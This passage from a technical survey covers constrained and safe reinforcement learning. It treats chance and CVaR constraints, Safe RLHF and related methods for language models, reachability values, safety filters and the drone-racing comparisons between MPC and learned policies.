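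The bound is much too strict when violations come in clusters. At ten steps per second, a flat-out run has about 41 violations. If a designer accepts speeding on 1% of runs and uses the bound to enforce this, the vehicle may drive flat out on only 0.024% of runs.

In a finite problem, the designer can avoid this by adding one bit to the state to record whether the run has already had a violation, and assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to any later ones. The expected cost then equals the probability of any violation, and the chance-constrained problem becomes an ordinary CMDP.

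However, a chance constraint doesn't limit how bad a violation is. If the vehicle may speed on 1% of its runs, its best policy is to drive as fast as it can on that 1%.

### The worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging over the worst runs only. For a total cost Z and a fraction ε, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it as

CVaR(Z) = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, with the integral running from 1 − ε to 1

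where F⁻¹(τ) is the cost that a share τ of runs doesn't exceed. With ε = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. (The paper also writes it as the average of Z over runs at or above F⁻¹(1 − ε), which can differ when many runs have the same cost. If the vehicle drives flat out on 24% of runs and ε is 0.5, the integral gives 2 s and the other expression 1 s.)

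Suppose a CVaR constraint limits the vehicle's speeding, averaged over the worst 10% of runs, to 1 s. Driving flat out on 2.4% of runs would meet the constraint and save 0.02 s on average. Speeding for 1 s on every run also meets it and saves 0.05 s, so that is the best policy. The constraint eliminates the flat-out runs, but the vehicle now breaks the speed limit on every run. The result is the same for any tail fraction ε below about 24%.

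| Limit on speeding | Best policy | Average time (s) | Top speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s on average | flat out on 24% of runs | 14.79 | 14.14 |
| 1 s on average over the worst 10% of runs | 1 s of speeding on every run | 14.95 | 11 |
| 1 s on every run | 1 s of speeding on every run | 14.95 | 11 |
| Any speeding on at most 1% of runs | flat out on 1% of runs | 14.99 | 14.14 |
| None | obeys the limit | 15 | 10 |

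Some papers use the name CVaR for a different quantity. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, applies it to a limit on the expected excess over a budget. If the vehicle's budget is 1 s and the expected excess may be 0.1 s, it can speed for 1 s on most runs and drive at top speed on 3.2% of them. The average over the worst 10% of runs is then 2 s. In general, an expected excess of β over a budget d guarantees a CVaR of at most d + β/ε.

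Estimating CVaR takes many samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a program that simply samples runs and keeps the worst α% discards the rest. When α is 1, it uses only one run in 100.

A designer also cannot get the same caution by rewriting the reward. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher average. Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if two rewards rank all trajectories identically and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. So no second reward on the same states and actions can have a return equal to, for example, the logarithm of the original return, which would produce this caution.

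Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for constraints. A single reward can rank policies as a constrained objective does only in degenerate cases, for example when every policy meets the constraint. Massiani and colleagues' theorem on penalties is consistent with this because it concerns only the best policies. Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex task rarely finds the best one.

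### How hard the stricter problems are

Problems with stricter constraints can also take much more computation to solve. Suppose a delivery robot has 10 units of charge and receives three offers in turn: one worth 10 points that uses 6 units, and two worth 7 points that use 5 units each. If every run must use at most 10 units, the robot should decline the first offer and accept the other two, for 14 points. Choosing which offers to accept is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general.

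If only the average has to stay within 10 units, the robot can accept the first offer, accept the second with probability 0.8 and decline the third. This policy earns 15.6 points on average, and a linear program finds it easily. But on 80% of runs, the robot needs 11 units and runs out of charge.

The knapsack problem returns if the policy must be deterministic, even when the budget applies only to average cost. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025), finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single constraint. Allowing random choices removes this difficulty for limits on expected cost, but not for chance constraints or for limits on total cost that must hold on every run.

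McMahan also considers "anytime" versions, in which the running total has to stay within the budget throughout the run. These matter if costs can be negative. For example, a robot that recharges on the way may end within the budget even though its battery would have run out halfway.

His algorithm gives the agent a budget b and lets it choose a budget for each state it might reach next. For an expected cost, the choices must satisfy

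c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b

Choosing these budgets is again a knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds costs to multiples of a small unit to leave far fewer combinations to check. For a fixed number of constraints, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a policy at least as good as the best feasible one, but the policy may exceed each budget by a small ε. McMahan proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general unless P = NP. Engineers can allow for the excess by setting each budget slightly lower, just as they would tighten a constraint to allow for a trajectory solver's tolerance.

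The vehicle's own speed limit is easier to handle. In a finite problem with known transitions, a program can compute the viable set and delete every action that could lead out of it. The result is an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. The hard cases are budgets that the agent can spend in many different ways.

### Average harm in language models

The same gap between averages and single cases appears when training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give responses that people prefer, and a run is a single response to a prompt. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one.

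"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" starts from the requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, the paper limits the average cost instead and adjusts a multiplier during training. After three rounds, human raters labelled 2.45% of responses to the paper's test prompts as harmful, down from 53.08%. The paper also tests seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, none of which balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

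A limit on average cost is especially weak when costs can be negative, because a safe response can then offset a harmful one. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The second response is harmful, but the average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint. Their method, RePO, replaces every negative cost with zero and requires an average of zero, which is the zero-budget CMDP again.

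They compared the two methods on two small models, using the same cost model for training and for this test:

| Model | Method | Average cost | Responses with a cost of at most zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B | before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
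| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% |

When trained with Safe RLHF, the second model comfortably meets the limit on average cost, yet almost a quarter of its responses are unsafe. RePO makes unsafe responses rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Both methods also depend on the cost model's scores. GPT-4 rated only 51% of the Safe RLHF Alpaca model's responses and 72% of the RePO Alpaca model's responses as safe, though these were mostly responses to other prompts.

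Later methods strengthen the constraint in different ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) test the trained model on held-out prompts and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is low enough. Otherwise, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. This guards against a lucky sample, but it still limits only the average cost. If 950 of 1,000 test responses have a cost of −10 and 50 have a cost of 10, the 95% upper bound is about −8.8, so the model passes a threshold of zero even though 5% of its test responses are harmful.

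*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF, which applies CVaR to the reward. For each prompt, the method maximizes the average reward over the worst fraction of responses.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. In its experiments, this method reduced harm more than Safe RLHF did, including on unfamiliar prompts, and kept the model about as helpful. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any percentile, but the constraint used adds up the improvements and ignores any percentile at which the new model is worse. Lowering the cost by 2 for 99% of responses and raising it by 50 for the worst 1% would count as an improvement of 1.98.

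Other successors balance helpfulness against harm differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off during text generation, without changing the model. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that also process images.

InferenceGuard aims to make every response safe. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, assume that costs are never negative and track the remaining budget as the model writes, using the same formula as Wachi and colleagues. The method assigns a very large cost to any response that uses up its budget and searches possible continuations for one that doesn't use it up. They prove that in the idealized problem, where this large cost is infinite, any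 policy with a finite expected cost is safe with probability 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a search through a limited number of continuations will find a safe one. In their tests, all responses were safe when they started from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, and 91.04% were safe when they started from Alpaca-7B, which had none.

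## Holding a learned policy to a constraint at every step

InferenceGuard records how much of a response's budget has been used. Robotics researchers use the same idea to impose a limit at every visited state, called a state-wise constraint. They also train policies on the worst moment of a run instead of a total, give each state its own multiplier, or correct each action before the robot carries it out.

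### Keeping count of the budget

*Sauté RL* (Sootla et al., 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large negative number once the budget runs out. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy. A vehicle, for example, can learn to drive differently depending on how much of its speeding budget is left.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much computation an exact version of this idea needs. For a run of H steps with a budget B, they require

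P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every k from 1 to H) = 1

This is the anytime constraint from the recharging robot example. Fuel in a car follows the same constraint, where driving has a positive cost, refuelling has a negative cost, and the budget is the size of the tank.

Their method replaces each state s with a pair (s, C), where C is the cost so far:

1. Start with the initial state and C = 0.
2. For each pair reached so far, keep only the actions that can't take C above B, whatever they turn out to cost.
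3. Add every pair that these actions can lead to, and repeat until step H.
4. Solve the resulting problem as an ordinary MDP.

Step 2 looks only one action ahead, so a car with 5 units of fuel left could still enter a town with no filling station where every road out uses 6. Step 4 prevents this by giving any pair with no permitted action a value of minus infinity and working backwards, so the best policy never enters that town.

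The solution is exact and never needs to be random, unlike the best policy for a CMDP, which sometimes does. If a random policy stays within the budget on every run, then each action it might take also keeps the run within the budget, so the agent can take the best of those actions.

The running time is proportional to D, the largest number of different totals C can have at any step. For the vehicle with 1 s of speeding and ten steps per second, D is 11. If the budget were instead 1 m of distance gained by speeding, measured to the millimetre, D could reach 1,001. In the worst case D doubles with every step, and the problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

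Rounding the costs again makes the problem manageable. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, which limits any excess over the budget to ε. This takes polynomial time if no single cost is enormous and the number of constraints is fixed. Lowering the budget by ε rules out the excess, but the return may be much lower, since with one litre less fuel, the car may not reach the next filling station.

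Both versions were tested on randomly generated knapsack problems. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounded version took about 2 s for 100 steps when the total was allowed to exceed the budget by 10%.

These guarantees require knowing the possible costs of each action before trying it. A learner without this knowledge discovers them by exceeding the budget, and McMahan and Zhu leave open how to learn without any violations. In larger problems, a neural network has to replace the exact solution. The agent's accumulated cost is still tracked correctly, but the network can only estimate whether the remaining budget is enough to finish the run.

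Tracking the remaining budget also adds little when the budget is zero, as it is for the vehicle's speed limit. The remaining budget stays at zero until the first violation, so Sauté RL's large negative reward works like the penalty for failure in *Safe Value Functions*, and the designer again has to make it large enough.

### Learning the worst moment instead of the total

A count of violations also doesn't show how close the vehicle came to one. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fisac and colleagues instead have the program learn the worst value the constraint takes at any time. Let h(s) be the constraint function, which is positive when state s violates the limit. The reachability value V(s) is the lowest maximum of h over the whole future that any sequence of actions from s can achieve. If V(s) is at most zero, some sequence of actions satisfies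 the constraint forever, so the states with V(s) ≤ 0 form the viable set.

The worst value over the whole future is either the present value or the worst value from the next state onwards. For a deterministic system, this gives the recursion

V(s) = max{h(s), min V(s′)}

where the minimum is over the actions available in s, and s′ is the state that each one leads to.

The vehicle approaching a wall shows that this gives the right answer. Let d be the distance to the wall and h = −d. To let h become positive, treat the wall as a line on the road that the vehicle can cross. Full braking from speed v takes v²/4 metres, so the vehicle stops v²/4 − d metres past the line:

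V(d, v) = v²/4 − d

The condition V ≤ 0 is then v² ≤ 4d, the viable set found earlier. To check the recursion, suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and chooses an action once per second:

| Action for the next second | V of the next state, starting 24 m away | V of the next state, starting 30 m away |
|---|---|---|
| brake at 2 m/s² | 1 | −5 |
| brake at 1 m/s² | 5.75 | −0.25 |
| hold 10 m/s | 11 | 5 |

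The formula gives V = 1 at 24 m and V = −5 at 30 m. Each is the lowest value in its column, as the recursion requires. The table also shows how a policy can use V. At 30 m, either kind of braking keeps the vehicle in the viable set, but holding its speed doesn't.

Learning programs use a discounted version, so that repeated updates converge to a single answer:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), min V(s′)}

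The discounted value is never higher than the true one, so it can make an unsafe state look safe. At 10 m/s and 24.8 m from the line, the vehicle can't avoid crossing it by 0.2 m. With γ = 0.99 and one-second steps, the discounted value is −0.35, which counts as safe. With γ = 0.999 it is 0.15, which correctly counts as unsafe.

V shows which actions are safe, but not which of them is best for the task. It also can't simply become another term in the reward, because a maximum over time isn't a sum. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two with an allowance z for the total cost of the task. Their program learns to minimize

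max{worst value of h, total cost − z}

For a given cost allowance z, the policy is chosen to minimize the larger of two values, the constraint function's highest value during the run (positive when the limit is broken) and the total cost minus z. The larger value is at most zero exactly when the run obeys the limit and its total cost is at most z. The allowance becomes part of the state and shrinks by the cost of each step. The best policy is the one that attains the minimum for the smallest z at which that minimum is at most zero.

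On the 100 m road, the cost is the travel time and h is v − 10. With z = 14.5 s, the best compromise has a top speed of 10.34 m/s and a value of 0.34. Because this value is positive, no run within the speed limit finishes in 14.5 s. The value first reaches zero at z = 15 s, the travel time of the fastest lawful run. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) gives the policy two objectives and uses the reachability value to switch between them. If this value classifies a state as viable, the policy maximizes reward among the actions estimated to be safe. In any other state, its objective is to minimize the worst future violation.

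The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It can represent safe actions even when they form separate groups, such as steering left or right of a pillar. A policy with a single bell-shaped distribution over actions can settle between the groups and steer into the pillar.

One of their tests is a speed limit like the vehicle's. A simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah earns reward for running but must not exceed a speed of 3.21. Each method trained five policies, and the table shows averages for runs of 1,000 steps:

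| Method | Reward | Steps above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,754 | 0.0 |
| average budget of 25 steps, ordinary policy | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| average budget of 25 steps, diffusion policy | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| reachability value with a learned multiplier | 5,014 | 391.7 |

Both methods with an average budget slightly exceeded it. In the last row, the multiplier fell to about zero in two of the five training runs, and the policies from those runs broke the limit at almost every step.

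The first row is close to perfect, but the method doesn't guarantee such a result. On a simulated quadrotor that has to stay off the ground and near its target, 2.2% of 500 runs violated a constraint with the standard settings, which estimate the minimum in the recursion from eight actions. With 32 actions, none of the 500 runs had a violation, but the quadrotor finished further from its target state (0.45 instead of 0.32 on the paper's measure).

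Li and colleagues prove that if the learned value is never wrong by more than ε, a threshold of −ε instead of zero excludes every state that isn't viable. With ε = 2 m, the vehicle would plan to stop 2 m before the wall. But their analysis assumes that ε is known and that the dynamics are deterministic. They say it is hard to tell when such an error bound holds, and their experiments use a threshold of zero.

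They also ran So and Fan's method on its original task, in which a simulated F-16 has to settle into a low altitude band without exceeding its flight limits. *Safe Score Matching* stabilized the aircraft more often than So and Fan's method and wrongly classified fewer starting states as safe.

### A multiplier for every state

A single learned multiplier can fail less dramatically than in the HalfCheetah test. Suppose the road's speed limit is 10 m/s but drops to 5 m/s outside a school. The linear penalty needs a multiplier above 0.1 to enforce the 10 m/s limit and above 0.2 to enforce the 5 m/s limit. With a multiplier of 0.15, the vehicle obeys the limit on the open road but exceeds it outside the school.

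A common multiplier above 0.2 would be enough if the vehicle followed the best policy exactly. However, many learning algorithms vary their actions at random, so the vehicle sometimes exceeds its intended speed and is penalized. A multiplier high enough for the school then makes the vehicle unnecessarily slow everywhere else. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) describes the usual result of a single multiplier as a policy that is too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

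The alternative is a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(x) for each state x. The policy then minimizes

−J(π) + ∫ λ(x) F(x) dx

where F(x) is the discounted number of future violations starting from x. An earlier method trained such a network by gradient ascent, which adjusts the network's parameters to raise λ(x) wherever F(x) is too high.

This tends to make training oscillate. Even a single multiplier lags behind the policy, as in the Lagrangian example where the vehicle alternated between lawful driving and driving at full speed. With a network, raising the multiplier inside a hazard also raises it in the safe area nearby, because the same parameters determine both. Also, once the policy avoids the hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, so the network can lose the high multiplier it learned there and the policy may return.

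Zhang and colleagues first calculate what the multiplier in each state should become:

λ_target(x) = max{0, λ(x) + ρF(x)}

They then train the network to match these targets by least squares. In a state without violations, the target is the current multiplier λ, so the training penalizes changes to λ there while λ rises in nearby states. In gradient ascent, such a state has no effect on the update.

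The policy's objective also includes a quadratic penalty with weight ρ, as in the augmented Lagrangian solvers for trajectory optimization. The penalty responds to a new violation immediately, before the multiplier adjusts. Whenever the remaining violations are too large, the program raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

They compared eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks, including speed limits and navigation around obstacles, with five training runs of 4 million steps each. Their method had the best combination of high return and low cost. It also trained more steadily than the gradient-ascent network, and the swings increased again when they restored gradient ascent and changed nothing else.

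The learned multipliers also make physical sense. The region of high multipliers around an obstacle grows as the robot goes faster, just as its braking distance does.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the method converges to is optimal. They assume that the networks can represent the required functions exactly and that each round finds the best policy. They also assume that the average of two policies never leads to more violations than the two policies do on average. Obstacles such as the pillar break this assumption. They also take for granted that an optimal multiplier exists, which isn't always true for a budget of zero.

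The experiments also relax the constraint to avoid overly cautious policies, allowing F(x) to be as high as 0.1, which is enough for a 10% chance of a violation at the next step. In practice, each state therefore has its own small violation budget.

### Correcting the action

Methods that rely on a learned value or multiplier can fail wherever the network is wrong. A safety filter instead checks each action against a model before the system carries it out. If the action is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the closest safe one:

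minimize ½‖u_safe − u‖² over all u_safe in the safe set for the current state

where u is the policy's output. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, count an action as safe only if some policy can keep the constraints satisfied forever afterwards. The engineer therefore needs the viable set, or a smaller set with the same property.

Control barrier functions are one way to write this condition. The engineer finds a function b(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the filter requires

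db/dt ≥ −αb

for some positive α. This means that b can fall quickly far from the boundary, but has to level off as it approaches zero. For the vehicle's speed limit, b = 10 − v and the condition becomes

u ≤ α(10 − v)

With α = 1 and a speed of 9.5 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². If the policy outputs 2 m/s², the filter applies 0.5 m/s².

For the wall, b = 4d − v² gives

u ≤ −2 + α(4d − v²)/(2v)

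At 10 m/s and 30 m from the wall, again with α = 1, the vehicle has to brake at 1 m/s² or more. At 25 m, it has to brake fully. The filter never requires more than 2 m/s² inside the safe set, because b already accounts for the braking distance. The simpler choice b = d wouldn't work, since the distance falls at v metres per second whatever the policy does at that instant.

When no suitable formula is available, the engineer can use a predictive safety filter. This is MPC whose objective is to keep the first control as close as possible to the policy's output while the plan meets the path and terminal constraints.

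Filters therefore require a model again, with its limitations. On the wet road where the vehicle overshot its mark, a filter that assumed normal braking could let the vehicle hit the wall. As in robust MPC, an engineer can allow for errors in the model but needs to know how large they can be.

### Training with a filter

A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm receives only the result of each policy output. This works with any learning algorithm. Alternatively, the designer can make the filter the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it to calculate how a change in the policy's output would change the filtered action. Markgraf and colleagues compare the two approaches.

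Both have to deal with action aliasing, in which different policy outputs become the same action. At 9.5 m/s, outputs of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s² all become 0.5. If the best acceleration would be 0.2 and the policy outputs 2, a slightly lower output has the same result, so comparing the two doesn't show that the output should be lower. With several controls, the program loses only the information about changes at right angles to the boundary of the safe set.

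The effect depends on the learning algorithm. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches make identical updates at every step when the algorithm uses a random policy and learns only how good each state is, not how good each action is.

Algorithms with deterministic policies usually follow the gradient of a learned action value. If the filter is part of the environment, this gradient should be zero beyond the boundary, but the learned value is never perfect and often still has a useful gradient there. If the algorithm differentiates through the filter, the gradient perpendicular to the boundary is exactly zero, however inaccurate the learned value is. Aliasing should therefore do more harm in the second case.

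The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the policy's output and the filtered action. If the filter is part of the environment, the designer subtracts this penalty from the reward. If training differentiates through the filter, the designer can add the penalty to the policy's training objective or, as Markgraf and colleagues propose, train a second network to predict the total of all future corrections.

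They tested these options with a deterministic algorithm called TD3. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, to steer past three obstacles, and to run a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the temperature comfortable. The table shows average returns over seven training runs, where higher is better. For the last two columns, it uses the best of four penalty weights:

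| Task | Filter in environment | Differentiated | Filter in environment, with penalty | Differentiated, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, differentiating through the filter did clearly worse than treating it as part of the environment on three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts. With a penalty, it did better on three and about equally well on the quadrotor. However, returns varied a lot between runs, and choosing the best penalty weight afterwards inflates the results of both versions. Differentiation also made training 3.6 to 12.5 times slower. Treating the filter as part of the environment is therefore the sensible first choice, unless the extra return is worth the computation.

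The penalty weight is as hard to choose as it was in an ordinary reward. Raising it from 0.1 to 2 on the pendulum, with the filter in the environment, lowered the return from −13.2 to −45.5. But a bad weight now reduces only performance, not safety, because the filter blocks unsafe actions at any weight.

The filter in this study requires the set of safe actions to be convex, so that the closest safe action is unique. When a pillar is in the way, the engineer has to choose a convex part of the set, which may allow passing on only one side.

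### A planner inside the policy

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, use a trajectory optimizer to plan a whole path, whereas a filter corrects one action at a time. Their simulated robots have to push a box to a goal without running into obstacles. The learned policy chooses only a subgoal, where the robot should go next. The optimizer then finds a path that stays away from the obstacles and ends as close to the subgoal as possible, and a separate controller follows it.

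This division suits the task because contact with the box is hard to model, while avoiding an obstacle is easy to write as a constraint. The learned policy must learn to push the box, but its reward doesn't need a collision term. If the policy chooses a subgoal inside an obstacle, the planned path stops before reaching the subgoal.

On the two hardest tasks, the robots succeeded more than half the time, about 20 times as often as the best earlier method with similar safety. Part of this gap arose because Yang and colleagues gave the earlier methods a cost budget of zero, instead of the 25 used in previous work, and the Lagrangian methods trained badly under it. The new method also worked on a real robot arm that pushed a box around obstacles.

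The method kept violations close to zero but didn't eliminate them. The optimizer checks the distance to obstacles only at points along the path, and it assumes that the robot can follow any sufficiently smooth path. It plans with a larger clearance than the task requires, to allow for errors in sensing and tracking. The method also requires stationary obstacles and a specification of which objects the robot may touch.

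### Protection during training

For a robot that learns outside a simulator, the methods differ greatly in how well they protect it:

| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the state | only if the possible costs of each action are known | exact in small known problems, otherwise as good as the learned policy |
| Reachability value | no | as good as the learned value |
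| Multiplier for each state | no | as good as the learned policy |
| Safety filter | from the first step, if the model and error bounds are right | the same, as long as the filter stays on |
| Planner inside the policy | partly | mostly, if obstacles are where the planner expects them |

A program that learns a reachability value has to visit unsafe states to locate them. In the speed limit tests of Li and colleagues, violations peaked within the first 100,000 steps and were rare afterward. The multiplier network of Zhang and colleagues led to fewer violations during training than gradient ascent, but it also learned from the violations that occurred.

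In the pushing tasks, Yang and colleagues kept the planner's multipliers fixed during training to save computation and encourage exploration. This turned its constraints into penalties with fixed weights, so the planner gave less protection than it could have. During testing, the planner adjusted the multipliers for each path, and the robots violated the constraints less often.

A filter can protect an untrained policy, but training with the filter doesn't necessarily make the policy safe without it. In the quadrotor task, with the filter in the environment and no penalty, the filter still corrected the trained policy about 194 times per run. The best penalty weight reduced this to about 46 corrections. If the filter were removed after training, the policy would still often choose unsafe actions.

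## Experiments that compare the two approaches

Filters and planners keep a learned policy within its limits only if an engineer can supply a good enough model. Several research groups have tested how much this matters by giving both approaches the same task. These tests can measure how well a controller does the task, how often it breaks a limit, and how much an engineer knows about its safety before using it. A good result on one measure is little evidence of a good result on the others. For example, a vehicle that averages 14.9 s over its 100 m but breaks the speed limit on one run in 20 is faster than one that takes 15.1 s and never breaks it. Neither result shows what would happen on a wet road.

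### Seventeen comparisons in one survey

Reiter and colleagues rate MPC as better than reinforcement learning at handling constraints, but they base this rating on conceptual judgement, not measurement. They also list 17 studies that compared the two on practical tasks, from greenhouse control to drone racing. Five of these included real-world experiments.

When the model was known, MPC performed better in most of the studies. Its cost was lower by less than 4% in a power system and a thermal energy system, and by 16% in controlling a building's temperature. Reinforcement learning performed better in two studies where the model was poor, one on an ocean current turbine and one on a system that combines several energy sources.

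These percentages measure only cost and don't account for constraint violations. A heating controller can always save energy by letting the rooms get slightly too cold, so a low cost means little unless the study also reports how often the rooms fell below the temperature limit.

The baselines also favour one approach or the other. Reiter and colleagues point out that the two studies with poor models didn't try robust control. The learning algorithms in the list, meanwhile, are all standard reward-maximizing methods, and none is designed to handle constraints.

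### How wrong a model can be

*Benchmarking model-free and model-based optimal control* (Koryakovskiy, Kudruss et al., 2017) examines how inaccurate the model can be before MPC loses its advantage over reinforcement learning. In the simulated task, a motor pushes a cart back and forth to swing up a pendulum and balance it, within limits on both the state and the force. MPC used the equations of motion, while the reinforcement learning program found its policy by trial and error.

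They then added friction to the pendulum's joint. In one version, neither controller could adapt. In another, MPC estimated the friction from recent measurements, and the learning program trained on the changed system for an extra 5% of its original training time.

MPC did better when it could identify the friction. When it couldn't, the learned policy earned more reward once the model error passed a break-even point. The study compared rewards and trajectories, so it doesn't establish which controller would violate its constraints first. The break-even point also depends on the type of MPC. A robust version would do slightly worse with a perfect model but might still outperform the learned policy at larger errors.

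### The drone race that reinforcement learning won

The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from drone racing. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, had a quadrotor fly through seven gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. They compared three controllers:

- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest trajectory in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it.
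- Contouring control follows a path but chooses its own speed, by maximizing progress along the path while staying close to it.
- The learned policy is a small neural network that converts the drone's state and the positions of the next two gates directly into thrust and rotation commands.

All three relied on the same simple model of the drone, which leaves out complex aerodynamics. During training, the learning program also varied the drag and thrust at random, a technique called domain randomization. The tests used the simple simulator with similar variations, a more realistic simulator, and a real drone. In simulation, each controller started from 50 random positions. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights:

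| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simple simulator, the learned policy was the slowest of the three but never failed. As conditions moved further from the model, it became the fastest and most reliable. On a more powerful drone, a learned policy reached 108 km/h and beat three professional pilots, including a former league world champion.

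Song and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that reinforcement learning is a better optimizer. To test this, they trained a policy on the same tracking cost that MPC minimizes. The policy followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC did in both simulators, and both controllers failed in the realistic one. This ruled out the first explanation.

The other was that reinforcement learning can optimize a better objective. They trained two policies with the same algorithm and without domain randomization. One had to follow the precomputed trajectory, and the other earned reward for getting closer to the next gate. In the realistic simulator, the policy that followed the trajectory failed, while the one rewarded for progress passed every gate.

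A time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind has none left to catch up. The tracking controller still steers toward where the drone should be by then, and may cut a corner and hit a gate. A policy rewarded for progress follows no schedule, so it can fly to the gate from wherever it is. Optimal control usually needs a planned trajectory as an intermediate step because its solvers require smooth objectives, and progress through gates isn't smooth.

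*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) similarly argues that a learned policy avoids two of MPC's problems during flight. MPC needs an accurate model of the drone, which is hard to obtain for fast manoeuvres, and its computing demands often restrict it to short horizons.

### What a crash cost

In this experiment, none of the controllers treated the gates as an explicit constraint during flight. For trajectory tracking, the planner required the trajectory to pass through the gates, but the MPC that followed it minimized only the distance from that trajectory. Standard contouring control includes the gates in the cost function by weighting path errors more heavily near each gate. The learned policy's reward included a 10-point penalty for collisions.

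The reward at each time step was

(decrease in distance to the next gate) − 0.01 × (rotation rate)

with distance in metres, plus 10 points for completing the run. Flying back and forth earns nothing. A crash ends the run, so besides the 10 points it costs all the progress the drone could still have made.

Suppose a careful drone makes 100 m of progress in the time allowed and never crashes. Ignoring rotation and discounting, it scores 110. A drone that is 10% faster scores 120 if it survives. If it crashes halfway, it scores 55 − 10 = 45. With a crash probability of q, its average score is

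120 − 75q

This is higher than 110 when q is below 13%. Raising the crash penalty to 100 points would lower this threshold only to 6%. The reward therefore favors driving faster even at some risk of crashing, as do the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited.

The same policy succeeded on every flight in both simulators, so the 15% of real flights that failed probably did so because the real drone differed from the simulators in some way. A larger penalty wouldn't have corrected that difference.

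The optimal controllers could also have flown more safely. In earlier work that Song and colleagues cite, trajectory tracking succeeded on every real flight when the planner used less than the drone's full thrust, with a lap time of 6.12 s. Reserving thrust provides the same kind of margin that tube MPC calculates, but here the engineers chose it themselves. The learned policy was 0.77 s faster per lap but failed on 15% of its flights, which may be a good trade in a race but not over a crowd.

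So the study shows that a learned policy can outperform two good optimal controllers that use an inaccurate model and leave no margin for error. It doesn't compare a penalty with a constraint, and it includes neither robust MPC nor a constrained learning algorithm.

### The gates as a constraint

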